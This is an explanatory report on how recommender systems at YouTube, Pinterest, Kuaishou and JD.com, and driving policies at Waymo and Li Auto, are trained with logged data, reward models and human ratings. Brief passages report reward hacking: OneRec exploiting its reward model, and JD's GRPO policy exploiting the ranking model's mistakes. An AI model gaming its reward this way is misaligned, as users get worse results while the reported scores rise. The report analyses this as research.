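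A company can also choose its survey question to suit its goals. Bakhshi and colleagues favoured the question about returning because it predicted retention. They trained a model to predict the answers, then boosted videos with high predicted scores and demoted those with low ones. In a 14-day A/B test, visits per user rose by 0.03% and reports of bad content fell by 1.36%. The questions about interests and about whether a video was worth the user's time did not significantly improve predictions of who would return. Meta's Reels team still reported better retention after training on the interests question. Both results are possible because weeks of better-matched videos may matter more than one answer about one video. The question about whether a video was worth the user's time is probably the closest of the three to what critics of engagement care about, but a company that judges surveys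 by how well they predict return visits would have little reason to use it.

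## How recommenders learn what to show

Once a company has defined a reward, it needs a policy that picks the items likely to earn it. Unlike a chatbot, which writes its answer from scratch, a recommender must choose from millions of existing items in a fraction of a second. Most companies split that job between several models, and a learned policy usually handles only part of it.

### Where the policy sits

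The first stage, retrieval (also called recall or candidate generation), cuts the catalogue down to a shortlist. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that narrow billions of items to a few thousand. One common design is the two-tower model, which Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) use in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*. One network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each item, and the system picks the items whose numbers best match the user's. The search is fast because the system can calculate the items' numbers in advance.

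A slower ranking model then scores the shortlist, often with a weighted sum of predicted reactions like the one used to compare the prank compilation with the bicycle lesson. A final re-ranking step may adjust the order, for example to avoid showing five videos in a row by the same person. Some companies have recently replaced these stages with one generative model.

| Stage | What it chooses from | What a policy decides there |
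|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The whole catalogue | Which items to consider |
| Ranking | The shortlist | Which items score highest for this user |
| Re-ranking | The top-scoring items | Their final order and mix |
| One generative model | The whole catalogue | The finished list |

A policy's place in the recommendation pipeline limits what it can achieve. A ranking policy cannot show a video that retrieval missed, and even if a retrieval policy nominates an excellent video, the ranking model may put it last.

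### Why most policies learn from logs

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy that Google trained for YouTube and explains why it learned mostly from recorded recommendations. A chess program can learn by playing millions of games against itself, but Google's researchers did not think they could simulate viewers realistically enough to train the policy that way. They could only find out how someone would react to a video by showing it to them.

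Another obstacle was that the data always came from an older policy, because Google collected data every few hours and updated the policy many times before releasing a new version. Much of the data came from different recommenders running on the same site, and discarding those records would have left far less to learn from.

Chen and colleagues write in their 2023 survey that recommenders suit offline learning because companies already record what users do, and because a very poor live decision can cost a lot of money.

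The YouTube researchers rejected PPO's approach of making only small policy changes between batches of new data. New videos arrive constantly and tastes shift, so a recommender's policy may have to change a lot, and reactions come in slowly given how many possible users and videos there are.

### Importance weighting

A log shows how people reacted to the old policy's choices. Importance weighting uses the same log to estimate how a different policy would have done.

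Suppose a log contains 1,000 recommendations. The logging policy showed item A 800 times and got 80 clicks, and showed item B 200 times and got 30, for an overall click rate of 11%. A new policy would show A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time. B appears in the log much less often than it would under the new policy, so an estimate of the new policy's click rate should give more weight to each click on B and less to each click on A.

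| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations in the log | 80% | 20% |
| Share under the new policy | 20% | 80% |
| Weight (new share ÷ old share) | 0.25 | 4 |
| Clicks in the log | 80 | 30 |
| Clicks after weighting | 20 | 120 |

The weighted clicks add up to 140, so the new policy's estimated click rate is 14%. The method works because multiplying and dividing by the same number changes nothing. With π(*a*) for the new policy's probability of showing item *a*, μ(*a*) for the logging policy's, and *r*(*a*) for the item's average reward,

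$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)=\sum_a \mu(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}\,r(a)$$

The left side is the new policy's average reward. The right side is an average over the logging policy's choices, with each reward multiplied by the weight π(*a*)/μ(*a*), and a developer can calculate it from the log.

The estimate assumes that B would keep its 15% click rate when more people saw it. If the old policy had shown B only to the users most likely to click on it, 14% would be too high. Real systems therefore use the probability of showing an item to a particular user in a particular situation, and errors in those probabilities make the correction less accurate.

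Now suppose the logging policy showed A 998 times and B only twice. The new policy would still show B 80% of the time, so B's weight rises to 0.8/0.002, or 400. If people still click on A 10% of the time, A contributes 2 percentage points to the estimate, and each click on B adds 40. The estimate is therefore 2% if neither viewer clicked on B, 42% if one did and 82% if both did.

If B's true click rate is 15%, the chances of these three results are about 72%, 26% and 2%. The results average 14%, so the method is still correct on average, but no single log like this one would give an estimate near 14%. The typical error has grown from about 2 percentage points to about 20, and bringing it back to 2 would take about 100 times as many recommendations. If the log didn't contain B at all, no weight could correct the estimate.

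The usual remedy is to cap the weights. With a cap of 20, each click on B adds only 2 points, so the estimate is 2%, 4% or 6%. The estimate varies much less, but it averages 2.6%, far below the true 14%. A cap makes a policy that favours rarely shown items look worse than it is.

Sequences of recommendations make the problem worse because the weights multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices in a row, the weight for the whole sequence is 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024.

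### YouTube's correction

Google's policy was one of many candidate generators at YouTube, and a separate model ranked the videos it proposed. Google trained the policy with a policy gradient, as Cursor does with its Tab model. But Google multiplied the update from each logged recommendation by its importance weight instead of waiting for users' reactions to each new version of the policy.

To show why the correction matters, Chen and colleagues simulated ten items with rewards from 1 to 10 and a logging policy that showed the worst items most often. Without the correction, the new policy chose each item with a probability proportional to its reward multiplied by its frequency in the log. By that formula, the items with rewards of 5 and 6 are each chosen about 14% of the time, and the best item less than 5%. With the correction, the policy learned to choose the best item.

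On YouTube, the researchers had no record of the logging probabilities. Many recommenders had contributed to the log, including some outside the team's control, and some always made the same choice in the same situation. The team therefore trained a second output of the network to predict which video the existing mix of recommenders would show, and used that prediction as μ. To limit the variance, they used only the weight for the current recommendation, ignoring those for later ones, and capped it at *e*<sup>3</sup> (about 20).

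There was one more difficulty. The standard correction trains a policy to find the single best video, but a YouTube page shows many. If the policy makes *K* independent picks and drops duplicates, a video with probability π on each pick has this chance of appearing somewhere:

$$\alpha = 1-(1-\pi)^K$$

With 16 picks, a video with a 20% probability has a 97% chance of appearing, so raising its probability further achieves almost nothing. Google multiplied each update by the rate at which α grows with π:

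$$\frac{d\alpha}{d\pi}=K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$$

For *K* = 16, this multiplier is about 14 when the video's probability is 1%, about 0.6 at 20% and almost zero at 50%. Training therefore sharply raises the probability of promising videos that the policy rarely picks and stops once they are likely to appear, which leaves some probability for other videos.

In a second simulation, with two good items worth 10 and 9 points, the standard correction put nearly all the probability on the better one. The new version split it roughly 60 to 40, judging by the chart in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The derivation assumes that a viewer responds to at most one video on the page and that each video's value does not depend on the others around it, though neither assumption is strictly true.

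Google tested the changes one after another on live users:

| Change | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on some randomised recommendations | +0.07% | Not reported |
| Adding importance weights | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Correcting for several picks (*K* = 16) | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| Raising the cap from *e*<sup>3</sup> to *e*<sup>5</sup>, or about 148 | −0.52% | Not reported |

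These effects do not add up to a total, because each successful change became part of the system that the next test started from.

The importance weights nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the old policy's favourites. Views also rose, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that people were enjoying themselves more. That interpretation is generous, because total watch time did not change, and the next improvement raised watch time while slightly lowering views.

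The test of the cap is more informative because raising the cap made the recommendations worse, even though in theory a higher cap makes the correction more accurate on average. The policy probably learned too much from a few rare videos that happened to do well. A follow-up test with *K* = 1, which turns off the correction for several picks, lowered watch time by 0.66%, close to the size of the original gain. These results are old, and YouTube may have changed its system since, but they are still unusually clear evidence about importance weighting from a live system.

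Matveev and colleagues at the Russian internet company VK have since tried keeping the weights for several later steps, using a public set of music-listening records. Their reward was 1 for a like plus a tenth of the share of the track the person played. By their estimates, the policy earned more reward per session than models trained only to predict the next track, and keeping several weights did better than keeping one.

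They made these estimates with a doubly robust method, which starts from a model's prediction and uses importance weighting only to correct its errors. In the first example above, suppose a model predicts click rates of 10% for A and 12% for B, which would give the new policy a click rate of 11.6%. But B received 30 clicks instead of the predicted 24. Those six extra clicks, each with a weight of 4, add 2.4 points and bring the estimate to 14%. The result is right on average if either the model or the logging probabilities are right. VK's researchers had to estimate both, and did not test the policy on live users.

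### Training and testing on simulated users

At Pinterest, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained *RecoMind* with simulated viewers, an approach Google had ruled out. The simulator was an existing recommendation model that had learned from 700 million sessions in a video feed to predict whether a person would watch a video, watch at least ten seconds of it, save it, hide it or leave.

A simulated session starts from a real user's recent history. RecoMind picks a video, the existing model predicts the user's reaction, and the simulator adds both to the history before RecoMind picks again. The session ends when the model predicts that the user would leave. Everything RecoMind learns about people still comes from the logs, but it comes through a model that can also estimate reactions to sequences of videos nobody has seen.

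The existing model would simply rank videos by the chance of a save. RecoMind estimates a longer-term value, *Q*, which adds the value of the best next choice:

$$Q(s,a)=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Here *r* is the predicted chance that the user saves video *a*, *s*′ is the user's state afterwards, and γ, which Pinterest set to 0.75, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a cookery video has a 12% chance of a save but tends to end the session, so the best next choice is worth only 0.10. Its value is 0.12 + 0.75 × 0.10, or 0.195. A travel video has only a 10% chance of a save but leaves the user wanting more, so the best next choice is worth 0.20. Its value is 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.20, or 0.25, so it is shown first.

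RecoMind started from the existing model's weights, so it had a sensible policy from the beginning. During training it chose the highest-valued video 80% of the time and otherwise sampled from the top quarter of the candidates. Any bad choices affected only simulated people. The reward was the predicted probability of a save. When the researchers replaced it with a yes or no, the policy had not improved after 500,000 training samples.

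Pinterest then used RecoMind at the ranking stage in an A/B test on 40 million users. People watched 8.85% more videos, watched 15.81% more videos for at least ten seconds, and saved 3.69% more. Sessions with ten or more interactions became 4.71% more common. Measures of diversity and fairness did not change.

These gains are very large for this field, probably in part because the baseline ranked videos only by the chance of a save. The comparison is a fair test of whether counting future saves helps, because both policies had the same immediate goal. But counting future saves also rewards a policy for keeping people watching, which the baseline's objective did not do. A ranking model that already gave weight to watch time would have been harder to beat.

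Kuaishou's user-author model, from Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, looks much further ahead. It tries to build a lasting relationship between a viewer and a video's creator, from a first click to following the creator and perhaps sending paid virtual gifts during a live stream. It does this by adjusting the scores of up to about 300 candidates at the ranking stage:

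$$\text{final score}=\text{ranking score}\times(c+w\,a)^b$$

The policy chooses *a* for each viewer and creator, while *b*, *c* and *w* are fixed settings. For example, if *b* and *c* are 1 and *w* is 0.1, choosing *a* = 3 raises a video's score by 30%, enough to move a video scoring 0.70 above one scoring 0.80.

The main difficulty is that the same viewer and creator may not meet again for weeks. Kuaishou stores only a limited history for each user, and the team could match just 47% of meetings to the previous one. They therefore trained another model to predict what the relationship would look like at the next meeting, and used its predictions to fill the gaps. Gifts appear in only about 0.01% of examples, so the network also learns to predict clicks, longer views and follows. Once deployed, the model sometimes tries a different adjustment at random to gather new data.

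In simulated sessions built from Kuaishou's public data, RecoMind's policy increased watch time more than sixfold compared with an ordinary ranking model. On Kuaishou's live short-video feed, in a test on 20% of users in November and December 2024, watch time rose by 0.131%, daily time in the app by 0.083% and weekly retention by 0.021%. Li and colleagues consider even a 0.02% gain in retention highly significant at Kuaishou's size. The live test suggests that a simulator can be useful for training a policy, but the gap between sixfold and 0.131% shows that simulated results can be a very poor guide to how much the policy will help.

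The same model had a larger effect on income in a separate test on a live-streaming feed, where the aim was to raise revenue. Revenue rose by 38.64%, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 60%. The number of people sending gifts rose by only about 5%, so most of the extra revenue seems to have come from larger or more frequent gifts.

### OneRec and its successors

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced Kuaishou's retrieval and ranking stages with one generative model in *OneRec*. It works much like a language model, but outputs video identifiers instead of words. Each identifier consists of three codes, each chosen from 8,192, and similar videos share some of their codes. The model takes the codes of up to 256 videos the user has watched or responded to and outputs the codes of the next five to show.

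Kuaishou's recommender first learned to imitate sessions that had gone well, such as those in which the user watched at least five videos or liked or shared something. Kuaishou then wanted to use DPO but had no ready-made preference pairs, because a user sees only one list per request and their reaction to any other list is unknown.

The researchers therefore trained a reward model on past behaviour to predict how long someone would watch the videos in a list and whether they would like a video or follow its creator. For a random 1% of training examples, OneRec generated 128 lists, and the lists the reward model scored highest and lowest became a preference pair. Each new version of OneRec then generated the lists used to train the next, so the lists were recent, but no user had reacted to them. Raising the share from 1% to 5% took five times as much computing and brought little further benefit.

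In a test on 1% of the main feed's traffic, OneRec increased watch time by 1.68% compared with the multi-stage system. Without preference training, the same model increased it by 1.21%, so most of the improvement came from the generative model itself. Deng and colleagues acknowledged that the system was weaker on likes and other interactions.

The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a later version trained with a variant of GRPO, again using a reward model to score the outputs. It warns that rewarding watch time alone can sharply reduce the number of videos people view, and reports slight reward hacking, which it attributes to a poorly defined reward. Matveev and colleagues object that this kind of training makes the policy agree with Kuaishou's ranking model without optimising anything long-term.

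With the next version, Kuaishou began training OneRec directly on what users did. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) explains that the earlier approach could generate and score new lists for only 1% of users, and that the policy could exploit the reward model's mistakes. By then OneRec was serving 25% of Kuaishou's traffic, so there were plenty of real user reactions to its own recommendations.

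Raw watch time favours long videos, so the new reward compares each viewing with how long the same person watched other videos of similar length. If someone watches 40 seconds of a one-minute video, and that is longer than they watched 90% of those other videos, the score is 0.9. Videos with the top quarter of scores in each batch get a reward of +1, videos that the user explicitly disliked get −1, and the rest don't affect training.

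Importance weighting caused trouble here too. OneRec had recorded the probability of each of its own recommendations, but no such probabilities existed for those from the old multi-stage system. The team set the weight for these to 1, which means no correction. Dislikes then made training unstable. When the policy already gives a disliked video a probability of 0.1%, the usual formula multiplies the update by 1/0.001, or 1,000, even though the probability can hardly fall further. Kuaishou changed the formula so that the multiplier in this case is about 1.

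The team also tested whether it mattered whose recommendations the policy learned from. Two versions trained on about the same number of examples. One used only recommendations from the old system, and the other also included OneRec's own. On the main app, they changed these measures relative to the previous OneRec:

| | Old system's recommendations only | With OneRec's own |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.165% | +0.227% |
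| Watch time | +1.054% | +0.648% |
| Videos viewed | −0.901% | +0.716% |
| Likes | −0.186% | +2.897% |
| Comments | −4.982% | +6.392% |

The version with its own recommendations did better on everything except watch time. This is good live evidence that a policy benefits from reactions to its own choices. The test doesn't show exactly why, because those examples were both closer to what the policy would show next and accompanied by the correct logging probabilities.

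However, training on real user feedback was not clearly better than training on a reward model. In another live test on the main app, time spent in the app rose by 0.299% with user feedback and 0.269% with the reward model. Comments rose by 0.9% with user feedback and 15.5% with the reward model, and likes rose by 2.4% and 6.6% respectively. The reward model combined several goals, while the feedback reward came mostly from viewing time, so each policy improved what its reward measured. Training on both kept time in the app at a similar level and recovered most of the gain in interactions. Kuaishou deployed the version trained on user feedback alone to keep the system simple.

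The full OneRec-V2 system, which includes a more efficient network, increased time in the app by 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on Kuaishou Lite in a one-week test. In a second experiment, the new model handled every request from test users, with no cached results. Likes, comments and similar interactions rose by 9.6% to 29.2%, but views of newly posted videos fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on Lite. Creators would have had far fewer viewers for their new videos, and the recommender would have had fewer reactions from which to learn whether those videos were any good.

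### When a higher reward score changes nothing

Xu and colleagues at the Chinese online retailer JD.com examined what happens when a policy relies too heavily on its reward model. Their policy is a generative model at the retrieval stage. Its reward is the chance of a click, as predicted by JD's production ranking model, which scores an item that a user clicked above one they ignored about 76% of the time. The ranking model was trained on items that JD had already shown, so its predictions are good for popular products but poor for rare or new ones.

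To test whether the ranking model helped, the researchers had the policy suggest 50 products for each user, then compared where the policy and the ranking model placed the product the user chose next. On average, the policy placed it 15.8th and the ranking model placed it 15.3rd, a very small improvement. With 128 suggestions, the ranking model did slightly worse than the policy.

The ranking model's effect differed greatly between cases, which the averages don't show. When the policy had put the right product outside its top third, the ranking model moved it up by 11 places out of 50. When the policy was already doing well, the ranking model either didn't help or made the results worse. The scores in these easy cases tend to be close together, so the differences between them are mostly noise, which GRPO magnifies when it divides by their spread.

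The team's method, AdaGRPO, therefore trains the policy to imitate what the user chose in every example, but adds GRPO only when two conditions hold. The policy must have ranked the right product outside its top third, and the ranking model must put that product in its own top third while placing five products suggested for other users in the bottom tenth. In JD's analysis with 50 suggestions, only about 12% of examples met both conditions.

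Plain GRPO shows why such a filter might be needed. By the end of training, the three simpler methods had reached these results:

| Training | Average click score from the ranking model | User's next choice in the top ten | Suggestions matching no real product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.198 | 11.01% | 0.08% |
| GRPO only | 0.216 | 10.39% | 0.89% |
| GRPO and imitation on every example | 0.239 | 11.06% | 0.59% |

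GRPO raised the ranking model's scores but made the policy worse at finding what people wanted. Combining it with imitation raised the scores by 21% and left accuracy almost unchanged. AdaGRPO's accuracy peaked at 12.18% during training and finished at 11.63%, with 0.27% of suggestions invalid. The accuracy measure has its own bias, since people could usually choose only from what JD's existing system had shown them.

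JD tested GRPO with imitation on live users from March 1 to 15. Its reward score was 21% higher, but none of the changes in engagement was statistically significant. Views of product pages rose by 0.09%, the click rate fell by 0.09% and time spent rose by 0.01%. The test could have missed a small effect.

AdaGRPO ran from March 24 to 31 and had statistically significant gains over its own control group of 0.43% in product-page views, 0.27% in click rate and 0.23% in time spent. People also clicked on products from a slightly wider range of categories. Xu and colleagues warn against comparing the two tests directly, because they ran in different weeks against different versions of the production system. The tests support using AdaGRPO over what JD had at the time, but they cannot show how much of its gain came from the filter.

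JD has also not found a way to scale up the method. It trained these policies on about 175,000 user histories from a single week, compared with about 100 million for ordinary imitation. When the researchers gave standard GRPO more data, the policy got better at exploiting the ranking model's mistakes, and its accuracy dropped sharply.

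## Human ratings and preferences in self-driving

A self-driving policy repeatedly chooses a path for the next few seconds. Developers usually start by training it to imitate recorded human driving, much as chatbots first learn to imitate written answers. Human judgements can then correct some of what imitation gets wrong, but they are harder to collect than judgements of chatbot answers, because a rater has to work out how a path would interact with every car, cyclist and pedestrian nearby. Most published work has therefore kept to recorded drives and simulators.

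### Why copying drivers is not enough

Imitation learning teaches a policy what people did in the situations they encountered. Once the policy is driving, its own small errors lead it into other situations. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car slightly off the centre of its lane. Its view now differs a little from the training data, so its next choice may be slightly worse, and the car can eventually leave the road. Good drivers rarely drift that far, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to recover.

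An open-loop test cannot detect this problem because it compares the policy's planned path with a recording, which stays the same whatever the policy plans. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions affect its later inputs, so errors can build up as they would on a road.

Imitation also requires a measure of how close two paths are, and the usual measures leave out things that matter to passengers. Yang and colleagues point out that two paths can be equally far from the human driver's even though one is smooth and the other brakes and accelerates hard for no reason.

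The direction of an error matters too. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with emergency braking. Suppose the human driver stopped 3 metres behind the car in front. A path that stops 4 metres earlier leaves a gap of 7 metres, while one that stops 4 metres later hits the car. Both paths have a squared error of 16, so training would penalise them equally.

A person could easily choose between the options in each of these pairs. Developers can ask people to make such choices, write rules that imitate them, or try to infer preferences from existing recordings.

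### Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic

Waymo runs a driverless taxi service, and by August 2026 its cars had covered more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* divides the company's AI into three parts. The Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator generates streets and traffic, and the Critic evaluates the driving. Waymo adapts one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, to each job. It then trains smaller models to imitate the large ones, which are too slow to run in a moving car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles.

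The Driver improves through two loops. In the inner loop, it drives in the Simulator and learns from rewards and penalties through reinforcement learning. This is online learning in the sense that the policy keeps producing new behaviour, but the mistakes happen in simulation and no person has to judge them.

The outer loop uses real trips and runs in repeated rounds:

1. The Critic searches records of fully autonomous driving for moments when the Driver did poorly.
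2. Waymo generates better alternatives for those moments and trains the Driver on them.
3. The new Driver goes through tests in the Simulator, where the Critic checks that the problem has gone.
4. Waymo releases the new version only if its safety process finds no unreasonable risk.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that feedback from riders and communities helps to identify what needs work. If several riders complained about abrupt stops at one junction, for example, Waymo could look up the recordings. By Waymo's account, the feedback helps to find moments worth learning from, and automated systems then label the data. Waymo has not said how much of this feedback it collects or whether it turns any of it into a reward.

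The Critic checks for dangerous or illegal driving, and also for rough turns and uncomfortable braking. Waymo does not say in either post that it trains the Critic on human ratings, though this might be expected because people judge comfort well and formulas measure it badly. The earlier post refers to "verifiable feedback signals" that come from the model's representation of objects and roads, which suggests that Waymo calculates at least part of the reward.

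Waymo argues that without a good Critic, the Driver would risk "grading its own homework". But the Driver and the Critic come from the same foundation model, so they may share some blind spots. Complaints from riders and residents are valuable partly because they come from outside that model. A separate system in the car also checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

Waymo is the clearest example here of a deployed system that uses human feedback, but the effect of that feedback is unknown. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. It does not report how much of the difference comes from either feedback loop, or from riders' comments in particular.

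### Waymo's rated driving scenes

Waymo has published human ratings of driving as a benchmark for researchers. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 recordings, each 20 seconds long, of events that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving, such as animals on the road, cyclists losing control and cars cutting in at speed.

A rater watches a recording and picks the earliest moment when the danger or obstacle is visible. A model generates up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and software sorts them by manoeuvre and narrows them down, usually to fewer than 12. The rater then picks three paths that differ from one another, at least one of which must be good.

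Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 points each for being unsafe, breaking the law or reacting late, and 1 point each for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. A path that reacts late to a falling scooter and passes dangerously close to it would score 6, though raters can deduct more when several faults occur together. The best of the three paths always scores at least 6.

Raters can see in the recording what other road users did next, which helps them spot a collision. But those road users were responding to the car's actual path. If the car had braked harder, the driver behind might have braked too.

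A new policy will almost never produce exactly one of the three rated paths. The benchmark therefore uses a formula, the rater feedback score, to give credit for coming close. It checks the policy's position after three seconds and again after five, and allows these distances from a rated path:

| Time | To either side | Ahead or behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 5 seconds | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

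These limits apply to a car that starts at 11 metres per second (about 25 mph) or faster. They shrink at lower speeds, to half the size for a car at walking pace. A policy within both limits gets the rated path's full score, *s*. Outside them, the score falls quickly:

$$\text{score}=s\times 0.1^{\max(e-1,\,0)}$$

Here *e* is the error divided by the limit, in whichever direction is worse. Suppose a rater gave a swerve 10 points, and the policy swerves too but is 1.5 metres to one side of the rated path after three seconds. Then *e* is 1.5, and the score is 10 × 0.1<sup>0.5</sup>, or 3.2. If the policy is back within the limits after five seconds, it scores 10 at that time, and the average is 6.6. When more than one rated path is nearby, the policy gets the highest score available at each time.

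Finally, any result below 4 becomes 4. A policy gets a 4 if it turns right when all three rated paths turn left, if it copies a path the rater gave 1 point, or if it takes a sensible path unlike any of the three. The scale therefore runs from 4 to 10, and a policy can have a good average despite a few terrible decisions.

The rater feedback score measures something that distance from the recorded human path misses. Across 19 entries to Waymo's public leaderboard, Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between the two. One entry, WayNet, was among the closest to the recorded paths but had a much lower rater feedback score than most.

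Researchers have also used the score as a reward. Two models were trained with GRPO: Poutine, which used the score as its reward, reached 7.99, and AutoVLA, which used a reward based on distance from the recorded path, reached 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute Poutine's larger gain from reinforcement learning to the choice of reward. That is plausible, but the models also differed in training data and style of reasoning, and Poutine had the advantage of training on the measure that the benchmark uses.

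In October 2026, the best published result was 8.135, from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026). The previous best was 8.079. Seo and Joa started with Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. They left the model unchanged and trained a small controller to set how strongly the written reasoning influences each of ten planning steps.

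The controller learned from 120 scenes rated by humans. On 358 other scenes, it raised Alpamayo's score from 8.236 to 8.303, so the human ratings added 0.067 on what is effectively a six-point scale. Seo and Joa also reported better closed-loop driving in a simulator, where the policy passed 262 of 300 scenes, up from 252. The controller in that test had learned from distances to recorded drives, so this result is not evidence that human ratings help.

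The rater feedback score is open-loop. It can show that a plan resembles one that a rater liked, but not what would happen if a car followed the plan and had to plan again. Xu and colleagues chose this design because simulating the cameras realistically would have taken too much computing time. Waymo has not said that it trains the Driver in its taxis on these ratings.

### Li Auto and aggressive driving

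Raters can agree that two paths are safe and still prefer different ones. One passenger wants the car to overtake a slow cyclist, and another would rather wait behind. A policy that imitates everybody tends to reproduce the most common behaviour, which may suit neither. Researchers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and several universities tried to change a policy's style with a method called TrajHF, described in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025).

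Most driving doesn't reveal a driving style, so the researchers first had to find moments that did. Labelling recordings by hand was too slow, so they sorted drivers' takeovers into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative". They used the sorted takeovers to decide which kinds of scene to search for in a much larger set of recordings. They then used rules to pick out the frames in which the car began to change speed or direction, and people checked a random sample.

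The team labelled 4,489 clips of human driving as aggressive, such as clips of drivers crossing into the opposite lane to get past someone. The original policy had learned from up to 487,812 ordinary clips.

The policy is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a path. For each aggressive clip, it generated eight paths. The reward for each path was

$$R=-\tfrac12\,(\text{average error})-\tfrac12\,(\text{error at the end})$$

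where both errors measure the distance from the path that the human driver took. GRPO then made the better paths in each group of eight likelier. A small imitation term kept the policy from forgetting how to drive normally.

Human feedback helped select the clips, and the policy then learned to drive more like the people in them. Nobody compared paths to produce the reward, so despite the paper's title, TrajHF is RLHF only in the broad sense. It has a lot in common with imitation learning on a carefully chosen dataset.

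The researchers compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same aggressive clips:

| Policy | Average error of its paths | Error of its closest path | Judged at least as good as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.49 | 0.77 | Not applicable |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.25 | 0.73 | 65.3% |
| TrajHF | 1.12 | 0.88 | 75.2% |

TrajHF's paths were closer to the aggressive drivers' on average, but the closest one was farther away than before. The policy's paths had become less varied, so one was less likely to match what the driver did. Reinforcement learning also makes chatbots' responses less varied.

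The last column comes from five professional annotators, who compared paths without knowing which policy had produced them. They judged which path better fitted the aggressive style, not which car they would rather ride in. Ties counted in TrajHF's favour, and the team had chosen 199 clips on which the original policy clearly missed the intended style. The 75.2% therefore shows that training changed the style, but not that people would usually prefer the new policy.

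TrajHF also scored 94.0 on NAVSIM, a widely used driving benchmark, well above the other methods listed. But for that test, the team left Li Auto's data out of pretraining and picked the final path from 100 candidates. The score is evidence that the planner was well designed, but it doesn't show that human feedback improved it.

Li and colleagues reported no road tests and did not say that Li Auto's cars use TrajHF. Road tests are rare in this field because, as Yang and colleagues explain, they require vehicles, safety drivers and permits that most academic groups cannot easily get. The few research groups that test real cars use different vehicles, routes and measures, so their results are hard to compare.

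### Rankings without raters

Human rankings take even more work to collect when a model predicts the movements of many road users at once. Waymo's MotionLM does this by choosing small motions in sequence, much as a language model chooses words. To rank two of its predictions, a person might have to follow more than 100 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (Tian and Goel, 2025) therefore derives rankings from recordings of what people actually did.

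For each recorded scene, the model generated 64 versions of the next few seconds. The researchers ranked these by how closely they matched the recording, then paired each of the 16 closest with one of the 16 farthest, labeling the closer version as preferred and the other as rejected.

Comparing positions moment by moment would have been the simplest way to rank them, but a pedestrian who sets off half a second late can still be behaving realistically. Tian and Goel instead used optimal transport, a method that matches moments in one sequence to similar moments in another at the lowest total cost:

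$$d=\sum_i\sum_{t,t'} c\big(\phi^i_t,\hat\phi^i_{t'}\big)\,\mu^i_{t,t'}$$

Here φ describes road user *i* at time *t* in the generated version, and φ̂ describes the same road user at time *t*′ in the recording. The cost *c* measures how much the two descriptions differ, and μ is how strongly those two moments are matched. The descriptions cover collisions, distance to the edge of the road, distance to other road users, control effort and speed. Collisions get a weight of 10 and speed a weight of 1, so a generated version with a crash is usually far from a recording without one.

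The researchers then trained the model on the pairs with a loss similar to DPO's, which raised realism on a public test of simulated traffic from 0.721 to 0.739. The improvement came from comparing good versions with bad ones. Training the model only to imitate its own best versions raised realism to just 0.723, because that also made the bad versions more likely. Treating every generated version as worse than the recording lowered it slightly, to 0.720.

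Training with only one pair for every two scenes made the model less realistic than before, because it overfitted an incomplete signal. More pairs fixed this, and they were cheap to produce because they needed no human labels. The model still scored lower than one with about 100 times as many parameters, which scored 0.761.

These rankings can make a recording more useful for training, but they add no new information about what people want. If the recorded drivers habitually followed too closely, the preferred versions will tend to do so too. Tian and Goel acknowledge that their measure does not always agree with human preference. When they ranked versions by comfort or progress alone, the model had more collisions.

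This work concerns simulated traffic, not the path of Waymo's own cars. People did not supply the rankings in the experiments, although a slide by Waymo engineer Vanhoucke in *Foundation models For autonomous driving* suggests they did with the words "User ranks MotionLM responses". A better model of traffic could make Waymo's Simulator more realistic, but Waymo has not said whether it uses this one.

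### Rules instead of people

Another way to avoid paying raters is to write down what makes a path good. Shang and colleagues did this for DriveDPO, using the scoring rule of the NAVSIM benchmark:

$$\text{score}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, and C for comfort. NC and DAC multiply the weighted average of the other three, so a path that leaves the road scores 0 however smooth it is. Comfort is worth at most a sixth of the total. A path with 90% of the possible progress and full marks for everything else scores (4.5 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.96.

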